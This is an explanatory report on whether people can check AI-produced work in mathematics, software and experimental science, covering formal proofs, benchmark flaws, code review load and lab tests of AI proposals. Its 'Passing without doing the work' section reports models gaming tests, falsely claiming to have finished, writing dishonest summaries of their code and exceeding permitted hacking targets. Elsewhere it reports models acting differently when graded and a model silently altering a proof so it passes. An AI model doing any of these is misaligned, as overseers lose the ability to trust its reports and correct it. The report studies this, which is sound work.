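Alpöge released 175,187 Lean files on 20 November 2026. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four of Buzzard's questions favourably. Volunteers had put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Without this step, a definition hidden in 17 million lines could have changed what the final theorem meant. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. The kernels checked this export instead of the original files, so malicious code in those files could not interfere with the check.

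*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records in detail the checks Sutherland ran at MIT. The files compiled without errors, and the main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. He used a version of Lean that still had the flaw Trail of Bits found, but the short axiom list rules out the proof having exploited it. Nanoda accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche did so in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64. Older copies of con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict because they did not support one construction in the proof. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Sutherland also checked the statement of the hypothesis by testing whether the proof yielded other statements known to be equivalent to it.

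Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had helped find the proof. This matters little here, though it would be a serious conflict of interest in most fields. Claude only operated the checkers, and anyone whose computer has about 100 GB of memory can download the exported proof and rerun the checkers on it.

None of this gave anybody an understanding of the argument. Alpöge said he was presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it (Mint, 2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft guide written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further claims but proves none of them outright. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent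 of the original length. It passed checks by six kernels. That is still very long, but a group of mathematicians could conceivably divide it up and read it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. By December no journal had published a complete human-readable account, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's president said that the rules dated from before AI. The two-year wait gives readers time to find mistakes in a written proof, but once several kernels have accepted a proof, the wait mostly gives mathematicians time to understand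 it.

### When the code and the paper differ

On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to the proof, a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity in it becomes infinite after a finite time. OpenAI released a paper for human readers along with Lean code. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the two and found that the code does not follow the paper's argument.

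They explain the problem with a simple cubic. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem says that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. It is true, because

p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1)

and for such x neither the square nor x + 1 is negative. Bastounis and his co-authors gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, a faulty proof that used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that both factors were never negative. Both steps are wrong. At x = 0 the true value of p is 1, but the faulty factorisation gives −1, and x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. They asked the model to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It silently corrected the factorisation and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted. A reader who took Lean's verdict as approval of the written proof would have accepted a wrong argument for a true theorem.

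This happens because, in such translations, the AI system usually revises its code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks the formal proof against the formal statement, but no step checks either against the paper. If the written proof is wrong, a faithful translation can never pass, so the system can succeed only by departing from the written proof. This is a form of optimisation pressure, since only a pass is rewarded.

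The differences in the Navier–Stokes case are more technical. In one lemma, the paper controls a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The code needs m + 5, so its result is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper bounds a pressure term by one measure of the fluid's velocity. The code uses a different method, and its bound also depends on how sharply the velocity varies from place to place.

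Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Anders Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the code despite the mismatch, but those who want to use a lemma from the paper in new research get no assurance from Lean that it holds.

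Mathematicians were still debating whether the proof answers the original question when Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* interviewed de Moura. Hales describes the theorem as blow-up "with forcing", meaning that an outside force acts on the fluid. De Moura said that the proof had also passed checkers built by members of the community. Those checkers cannot show whether OpenAI chose the right theorem to prove.

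Bastounis and his co-authors also argue that no algorithm could guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text. They show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose can be harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program halts. But this worst-case result doesn't settle whether someone can compare a particular paper with its code. GPT-6 Astra pointed out each of the two mismatches in about three minutes, though confirming them by hand was still slow and delicate.

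### Proofs without a formal version

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error in one had invalidated a construction that the other two used. None of the three had a Lean version. By OpenAI's count, reported in The Indian Express, 300 of the remaining 719 main results have been formalised, which leaves 419 manuscripts for people to judge by reading. One known error is weak evidence of how often the manuscripts are wrong, because there may be others that no one has found.

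Even the manuscripts with code need careful reading, because code can pass the kernel's check without stating the paper's main theorem. Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code did not state the main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

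Human referees cannot easily absorb the rest. Twelve of them could not certify the Kepler proof in four years. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, objected to asking researchers to work unpaid on a deluge of proofs that may not even be meant for human readers. There are too many manuscripts for too few specialists, which is the shortage of throughput that Shlegeris described.

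Formalising more proofs would help, and it has become much easier. Anthropic's Claude produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, though it started from a known argument. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026), a mathematician who uses Lean to improve his own research, gives instructions that he says any colleague with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own results. An author who knows the intended theorem is well placed to check the formal statement, but an AI-written manuscript may have no such author.

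Outsiders know least about OpenAI's result on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. On 26 October the company said that its model had proved that the theory "exists", meaning that it has a sound mathematical footing. It has not released the 1,147-page proof. Hindustan Times reported that a "shepherding committee" of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof and wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. Until then, other mathematicians can judge only OpenAI's record and the committee's reputation. The committee may spare them from wasting time on a broken proof, but it has fewer people than the Kepler panel, and its approval would not let anybody else check the work.

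### Whether a theorem is worth having

A kernel checks only that a proof is correct, whether the theorem is deep or pointless. When Anthropic announced its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard wrote that mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" from it, in a post quoted on Hacker News. He was already 99.9% sure the theorem's proof was sound. His own project to formalise the theorem was also meant to add to Mathlib and produce a document that would let people explore the modern proof, and he doubted that Anthropic would produce one. At a meeting in October, he said the AI laboratories were doing only one part of the job.

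In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, reported by The Indian Express, Tao went further and argued that pursuing only solutions to problems now does mathematics lasting harm. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a landscape but are not the purpose of the journey. Mathematicians who fail to solve a problem often invent useful methods in the attempt. If an AI system solves it first, they may never look for those methods.

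Buzzard sees nothing wrong with a proof that no single person understands. Some papers have 20 authors, each of whom understands only one part. But when Alpöge released the Riemann proof, there may have been parts of it that no human understood. The Fields medallist James Maynard welcomed the result, but International Business Times reported that he was a little disappointed that an AI system had found it.

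People can still judge what a result means after a machine has settled whether the proof is correct. In August Claude failed to resolve the Riemann Hypothesis but produced a partial result. According to Anthropic, Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman studied what was new in it and how it related to earlier research, while another member of staff worked with Claude on a Lean version. No machine checked Alpöge and Furman's judgement about what the result meant. A mathematician may wait decades to learn whether an idea was fruitful, and experts can disagree even then.

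### Grades for mathematics

The grades depend heavily on what the overseer is judging:

| Criterion | Formal proof of a vetted statement | Written proof only | Importance of a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Strong | Partial | Weak |
| Feedback delay | Strong | Partial | Weak |
| Ground truth | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Cost of error | Strong | Strong | Partial |

Mathematics is strong on ground truth and cost of error when the question is whether a theorem is true. Every proof is either valid or invalid, and authors can usually withdraw an invalid one before it does much harm, although the error may already have spread to papers that build on it. An encryption system that relied on a false theorem would be an exception. Verifiability and feedback delay are strong only when the proof is formal and people have checked its statement. An unreleased proof, such as the Yang–Mills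 one, is weak on verifiability for everyone outside the committee. Judging importance gets a partial grade for cost of error because a mistake can misdirect years of research.

AI systems are now better than many of their overseers at finding and formalising proofs. De Moura recalled that Buzzard laughed in April 2026 when someone asked whether AI would help with his five-year Fermat project. Claude produced the project's formal proof within months. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end of the Riemann proof. He had still steered the research towards a promising approach before Claude went beyond the mathematics he knew.

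## Do tests and code review keep up with AI-written software?

Lean can check a proof because mathematicians first agree on an exact statement of the theorem. Most software has no equally exact specification. A customer might ask for a sign-up page that rejects invalid usernames and leave the programmer to decide which usernames are invalid. Programmers therefore rely on several weaker checks, which range from seconds of computer time to hours of a skilled person's work. AI systems have increased the amount of code to check much faster than companies have found reviewers.

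### Five checks and what they miss

The easiest check is to compile the program, which means translating it into a form that a computer can run. This exposes misspelt names and mismatched data types. Automated tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. In code review, another programmer reads a proposed change before it joins the main version. Running the program in production, where real customers use it, exposes faults under conditions nobody planned for. Formal verification, the most demanding check, requires someone to write a precise specification and then prove, often with a proof assistant, that the program meets it for every possible input.

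| Check | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling | Seconds of computer time | Code that runs but does the wrong thing |
| Automated tests | Writing the tests | Inputs that nobody thought to test |
| Human review | A skilled person's time | Faults the reviewer doesn't notice or has no time to look for |
| Use in production | Harm to users when something fails | Faults that nobody has triggered yet |
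| Formal verification | Often more work than writing the program | Anything the specification leaves out or gets wrong |

The order is only approximate. A day in production might show that customers find a program useless, which a proof that it meets its specification won't show.

A bug in Django, a popular tool for building websites, shows how wrong code can pass its tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the faulty pattern, which this short function uses to check usernames:

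```python
import re

def valid(name):
    return re.match(r'^[\w.@+-]+$', name) is not None

assert valid('alice')
assert valid('alice@example.org')
assert not valid('alice smith')
assert not valid('')
```

The last four lines are tests, and the function passes them all. The pattern should allow only letters, digits and the symbols _ . @ + and -. But in Python the dollar sign matches the end of the text or the position just before a final line break. The function therefore accepts "alice" followed by a line break, so two people could have usernames that look identical on screen. The fix was to replace `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the end of the text.

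A reviewer would catch this only if they knew the rule about dollar signs. The bug could go unnoticed in production for years, because people rarely type a line break into a username unless they want to cause trouble. Formal verification would expose it if the specification required every accepted name to contain only permitted characters, because the proof would fail. If the specification merely repeated the faulty pattern, the proof would succeed and the bug would remain. Claude's 11-day formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that such proofs may come to take much less effort to write, but somebody still has to get the specification right.

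### Faults that show late

A programmer can find out within minutes whether a program runs, how fast it is and whether it handles common inputs, but security flaws can stay hidden until an attacker looks for them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in expert-led tests, with its production safeguards off, the model used previously unknown vulnerabilities to run code of its choice in hardened browsers. Neither public use nor whatever testing and review the browser makers had done had exposed those flaws. If OpenAI's account is right, AI systems could uncover security flaws sooner, though attackers may learn of them before defenders do.

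Problems with maintainability, meaning how easily other people can change the code later, also take time to appear. The evidence on AI-written code is mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found more complex code and more technical debt, the future work that shortcuts create. It also cites a controlled experiment in which developers who took over code written with AI help found it no harder to change than code written without it.

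### How often tests give the wrong verdict

Developers of AI systems have relied heavily on tests to judge whether code is correct. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. It contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Three experts independently screened each problem for fairness. The AI system receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix. It succeeds if its change passes hidden tests, which check whether the problem is fixed and whether anything else broke.

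In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded one particular way of writing the solution. For example, one set of tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. About 82 problems were faulty, which is at least 16% of the full set. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that only 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems were flawed.

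These faults make good work fail, but OpenAI also found passes that did not reflect skill. For some tasks, every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem description, which means that this material was in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's written reasoning drew on information about that parameter from Django's release notes.

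OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 tasks are broken. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of these passes are probably undeserved, because in some tasks the tests cover too little of the requested feature to catch an incomplete fix. Human engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, but OpenAI's AI-assisted review did so in only 4.1%.

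METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with the judgement of maintainers, the people who look after the code. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved 68% of them. METR adjusted for this strictness, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

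Many of the refusals concerned style or a project's conventions, but in others the change broke other code or did not solve the problem. The jobs were small, with the human-written changes averaging only about 17 lines. The result may understate what AI systems can do now, because the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and no model could revise its work after criticism as a human developer would. Human review is also a noisy measure, since the maintainers would have approved only 68% of the work that their own projects had already accepted.

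METR checked 27 problems for good work that failed the tests and found it on only one. OpenAI's audit suggests a much higher rate, but OpenAI had picked problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely.

### Passing without doing the work

A programmer could also pass the four username tests with a function that approves "alice" and "alice@example.org" and refuses everything else. Few people would bother, but developers train AI systems by rewarding code that passes tests, which also rewards this trick. Developers measure how often models cheat by giving them coding tasks that have no honest solution, so any attempt to pass is cheating. They publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

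*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* draws on these cards for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. *Reward Hacking* summarises Anthropic's figures for two other models, with and without a prompt that discourages cheating. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports how often Anthropic's models gave dishonest summaries of their own code.

| Model | Behaviour | Rate | Reported in |
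|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 45.0%, or 37.5% with the prompt | *Reward Hacking* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 45% | *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 37.5%, or 20.0% with the prompt | *Reward Hacking* |
| GPT-5.5 | Falsely claiming to have finished | 29% | *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* |
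| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Dishonest code summaries | 65.2% | Digital Applied |
| Anthropic's June 2026 release | Dishonest code summaries | 4.6% | Digital Applied |

The identical 45% for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 may be a coincidence, or one account may have the wrong model. None of these rates applies to ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

Honest summaries from a model matter most to reviewers who have no time to read the code. Newer models seem to behave better. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible hacking tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Misleading claims about the model's own capabilities fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. But a model may score well because it recognises that it is being tested. Digital Applied notes that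 Anthropic's card describes its June model acting differently when it detects that it is being graded, and OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### More code for each reviewer

One study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that becomes part of the main version when merged. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then, AI tools had written about 90% of pull requests.

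The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but the number of changes they approved without comment roughly doubled.

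Despite this, the company merged nearly the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse. This is reasonable, because developers would have reversed more AI-written code if it had been failing badly in ways that people notice at once.

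These rates are a much weaker measure of damage that takes longer to appear. The merge rate depends on how strict reviewers are, and they had become more lenient. If the share of changes that are reversed stays level while the number of changes triples, the number of reversals triples too. Developers reverse a change only after noticing something wrong, so the username bug would not have affected either rate. He and colleagues acknowledge that both measures miss defects, incidents and poor maintainability. They also caution that developers may have used AI for safer changes, and that one company with unlimited AI budgets is probably not typical.

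Review is limited in open-source projects too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, though maintainers may have looked without leaving a comment. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI help received no explicit review before they were closed. Contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members, although they presumably knew the code less well.

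The evidence is mixed on whether AI-written changes slow reviewers down. A study by He and colleagues found that these changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than human ones on average, but suggests that developers may give simpler tasks to OpenAI's Codex, the agent whose pull requests merged fastest.

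Porting a program to another language is easier to supervise than writing one from scratch, because the old version can supply the expected answer for any input. In July 2026 a single engineer supervised the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. In a port like this, an engineer can run both versions and investigate only the differences. Rust's compiler also rules out many errors in how a program uses memory. But the comparison covers only the inputs that someone tries, and the new version may inherit the old one's bugs.

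### Auditing what people understand

A pull request may have a human's approval and still contain code that no human understands. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing for this at AI laboratories. An independent auditor would choose an important piece of work and question the people responsible for it for perhaps ninety minutes, much as examiners question a doctoral student. Staff could use AI tools to find and display material, but not to answer the questions. For each important part, at least one of them would have to explain it, including how it fails, and show that they understood it when they approved it.

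If the team failed, the laboratory would have to stop releasing anything that depended on the work until somebody understood it. Repeated failures would cost the unit its permission to release and could force it to withdraw earlier releases. If a share q of all work would fail an audit, the probability that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each audit has a 25% chance of finding a failure, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one. If each has a 5% chance, reaching 99% takes 90 audits. But finding a single failure doesn't show how common failures are, because even at 5%, 17 audits would find at least one 58% of the time.

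The proposal deals with the shortage of attention better than with the difficulty of the code. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm overseers long before any of it is beyond expert understanding, which is close to Shlegeris's view. An audit would give staff a reason to read what they approve, but it would not show that the code is right. The people who wrote the username function could have explained everything in it except one fact about dollar signs. Laboratories would also need auditors as knowledgeable as their engineers, whose knowledge may be declining. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who learned a new library with AI help became worse at understanding, reading and debugging code.

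### Code that can be rolled back and code that cannot

Faults in much everyday software are easy to reverse. A company that runs its product online can release a change to a small share of users, watch for trouble and restore the previous version within minutes, though that does not retrieve leaked passwords. When a program controls a radiotherapy machine or a power grid, a fault can injure people before anyone can restore the previous version. Flaws in code for training AI systems are also hard to reverse. Bodkin and colleagues point out that if such a flaw affects the trained model, the developer may have to retrain it, provided anyone detects the flaw at all.

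If every change the maintainers would refuse counts as wrong, METR's result suggests that a change that has only passed its tests has about an even chance of being right. This standard is harsh, because some refusals were about style. By the threshold given earlier, p > L/(B + L), accepting such a change makes sense only if a mistake would do less harm than a success would do good. That may be true of a minor feature on a website, but not of a radiotherapy machine, where the possible harm can justify the work of formal verification.

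### Grades for software

| Criterion | Whether the code works | Whether it is secure and maintainable |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Partial | Partial |
| Feedback delay | Strong | Partial |
| Ground truth | Strong | Partial |
| Cost of error | Strong if it can be rolled back, weak in critical systems | Partial, or weak in critical systems |

Even whether code works can only be partly checked, because tests and review catch many errors but still pass changes that don't solve the problem. Security can only be partly checked because a successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but failed attacks, however many, don't prove that the code has no flaws. Maintainability can only be partly checked because experts disagree about what good code looks like.

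AI systems have passed their overseers most clearly in the amount of code they write. They may also be better than most reviewers at finding security flaws, judging by OpenAI's results with Astra. Human maintainers could still find fault with much of what the 2025 models produced when they judged whether a small change belonged in a project. Some people at the laboratories no longer look for such faults themselves. According to Bodkin and colleagues, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. A colleague who posts as "roon" said that people had still been reading the code a generation or so of models earlier, and that staff now had little choice but to ask another copy of Astra to read what Astra had written.

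## How quickly does an experiment expose a wrong scientific claim?

A programmer can rerun a faulty program within seconds, but a biologist may wait weeks for cells to grow or for mice to develop tumours. Experiments can settle questions that no reviewer could settle by reading. Whether a protein binds to its target doesn't depend on what anyone expected, so experimental science has a ground truth. But every experiment takes time and money, and somebody has to interpret the resulting measurement.

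### From a hypothesis to an accepted finding

Suppose an AI system proposes that a drug slows a certain cancer by blocking a particular enzyme. Researchers first derive a prediction, for example that treated mice will have smaller tumours after four weeks than untreated mice. They run the experiment and test whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. Other laboratories then try to repeat the result, and scientists come to accept the claim as related experiments agree with it.

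An overseer who knows much less than the AI system can still help at several of these steps. They can require the researchers to record the prediction before the experiment starts, keep whoever measures the tumours from knowing which mice received the drug, and have a second laboratory repeat the work. They can also see for themselves if the treated tumours are no smaller than the untreated ones.

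It takes more expertise to notice that an experiment doesn't test the hypothesis. Smaller tumours would show that the drug works in mice, but it might work by poisoning cells in general. Researchers could check this by giving the drug to mice whose tumours lack the enzyme, but an overseer may not know to ask for that test. If the tumours don't shrink, the hypothesis could still be right, because the dose may have been too low.

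### Blind scoring of protein structures

Protein structure prediction is about as easy to supervise as science gets. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested predictions of these shapes every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published, or will soon measure. Teams submit predictions without seeing the answers, and independent assessors compare them with the measured structures. The main score is

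(P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within one ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of their measured positions, P₂ the percentage within two, and so on. A prediction with 70%, 90%, 98% and 100% of its amino acids inside the four limits would score 89.5.

In the 2020 CASP contest, which compares predicted protein structures with laboratory measurements, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100. Scores of about 90 counted as comparable to experimental results. Assessors could see that the predictions were accurate without understanding how the system made them. But the contest works only because laboratories measure the structures, which is slow. For proteins that nobody has measured, users depend on AlphaFold's own confidence estimates, though researchers can test the reliability of those estimates using proteins with known structures.

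### What the A-Lab made

The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, shows that a dispute can continue after the measurement. Its software chose compounds that calculations predicted to be stable and devised recipes from the scientific literature. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products. In November 2023 its builders reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, according to the abstract on QxMD.

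The software identified products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, so each compound has a characteristic pattern of peaks. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the products and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that automated analysis of such patterns was not yet reliable. They also objected that the predicted compounds had each element in its own positions in the crystal. In real materials, elements often share positions at random, and the resulting disordered compound may already be known. The ordered and disordered versions can have very similar patterns that differ mainly in a few weak peaks. Leeman, Liu and colleagues estimated that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known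 disordered compounds.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, posted further data in December 2023 to support the original identifications. According to Chemistry World, he accepted that a human could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. At least a year later, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledged the concerns about identification and novelty in *Author Correction*. A peer-reviewed manual re-analysis supported 36 of the 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive, according to Briefly's *Author Correction*. The corrected paper says that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

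Most of the identifications therefore held up in the authors' re-analysis, but the more exciting claim became much narrower. An overseer without training in crystallography could not have raised either objection, but could have asked a crystallographer to check the patterns before publication. Automation had sped up both the chemistry and the interpretation, and the critics found most of the faults in the interpretation.

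### How long wrong findings survive

Critics examined the A-Lab's results within weeks because the claim was famous. Most findings get much less attention. The Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies that three psychology journals had published in 2008. They used the original materials where possible and enough participants to have, on average, a 92% chance of detecting an effect of the size first reported. Of the original studies, 97% had found statistically significant effects. If all those effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89% of the replications should have found significant effects too, but the group reported in 2015 that only 36% did. The effects in the replications were on average half as large as in the original studies.

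The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers published between 2010 and 2012. None of the papers described its experiments fully enough for the team to design a replication without asking the authors for more information. By 2021 the team had completed only 50 experiments, from 23 papers. The positive effects were typically 85% smaller in the replications than in the original papers. By the project's combined criteria, 40% of the positive effects and 80% of the null results held up.

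A failed replication doesn't prove the first result was wrong. The second laboratory may have used different cells or recruited different people. Critics of the psychology project, led by Daniel Gilbert, argued that some of its replications departed too far from the originals. Even so, many of these findings had stood for seven to eleven years before anybody published a systematic test of them. The experiments could take only weeks, but scientists got little reward for repeating them. An AI system that draws its hypotheses from the published literature can inherit these mistakes, and an overseer who checks the hypotheses against the same literature will find support for them.

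### Laboratory tests of AI proposals

In February 2025 Google described an "AI co-scientist", a group of AI agents that write hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. The system suggested existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, and specialists helped choose which to test. Several of the tested drugs slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish. Such a result justifies further work, but showing that a drug helps patients requires a clinical trial.

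Another test used a then-unpublished result from José Penadés's group at Imperial College London. The group had spent years working out how certain genetic parasites of bacteria spread between species. In two days, the AI system produced a top hypothesis that matched their answer, that the parasites take tails from different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. New Scientist then pointed out that the system had been given a 2023 paper by the same group that already described the parasites stealing phage tails. The group's experiments still supported the hypothesis, but the system had less to infer than it first seemed.

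In 2026 researchers tested AI proposals in larger batches and reported how many failed. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Собрать и объяснить* (2026) describes a generative model that proposed changes to the genome of ΦX174, a very small phage. In November Anthropic reported on vaults, hollow protein shells known from animal and plant cells. Claude had found genes similar to those for vaults in bacteria and phages, and *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) gives the test results. The third batch, described in Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, was of binders, small proteins designed to attach to a chosen target.

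| AI proposal | What researchers tested | What worked |
|---|---|---|
| Phage genomes | Almost 300 variants | 16 were viable |
| Vault genes | 44 genes | 15 gave soluble protein, and 7 of those formed vault-like shells |
| Protein binders | Designs for 15 targets | Over 20% overall, but from 0% to 90% depending on the target |

The laboratory test had a clear outcome in all three cases. An overseer who could not have designed a phage genome can still see whether the phage infects bacteria. Two outside laboratories tested the binders, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, although Anthropic reported the results itself. Results varied enormously between targets, so a good average is weak evidence about the next target.

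The vault experiments showed that the proteins assemble, but not what vaults do in bacteria. Their function is unknown even in human cells. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reported that Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and now advises the project, told *Science* it was hard to separate Claude's contribution from that of the company's huge resources. Anthropic said that some of Claude's ideas had led to useless experiments.

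### The enzyme system and the Copenhagen group

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the discovery of an enzyme system in phages. The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Its gene sits beside a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA units that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reported that 949 agent sessions had worked for 21.5 hours without human intervention. They narrowed about 3,500 candidate systems to 20, according to *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026).

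Some parts of the announcement are much easier to check than others. The genome of a phage called MarsHill has been public since 2021, so anyone with the right software can look for the repeats in it. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues also report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the phage makes large amounts of RNA from the repeats during infection, and that this RNA appears as separate units. Another laboratory could repeat that measurement.

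Nobody yet knows what the system does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the finding "preliminary" but said it might be a new gene-editing mechanism, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Only further experiments can show whether it is. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a widely shared post in which one biologist argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery lies in working out what it does.

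No experiment can settle who found the system first. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the announced finding matched it. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he said he had first found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group had identified the associated RNA more than a year before the announcement, using the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic credits its AI with finding. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and a manuscript to Claude, and worried that Anthropic had used them to train later models.

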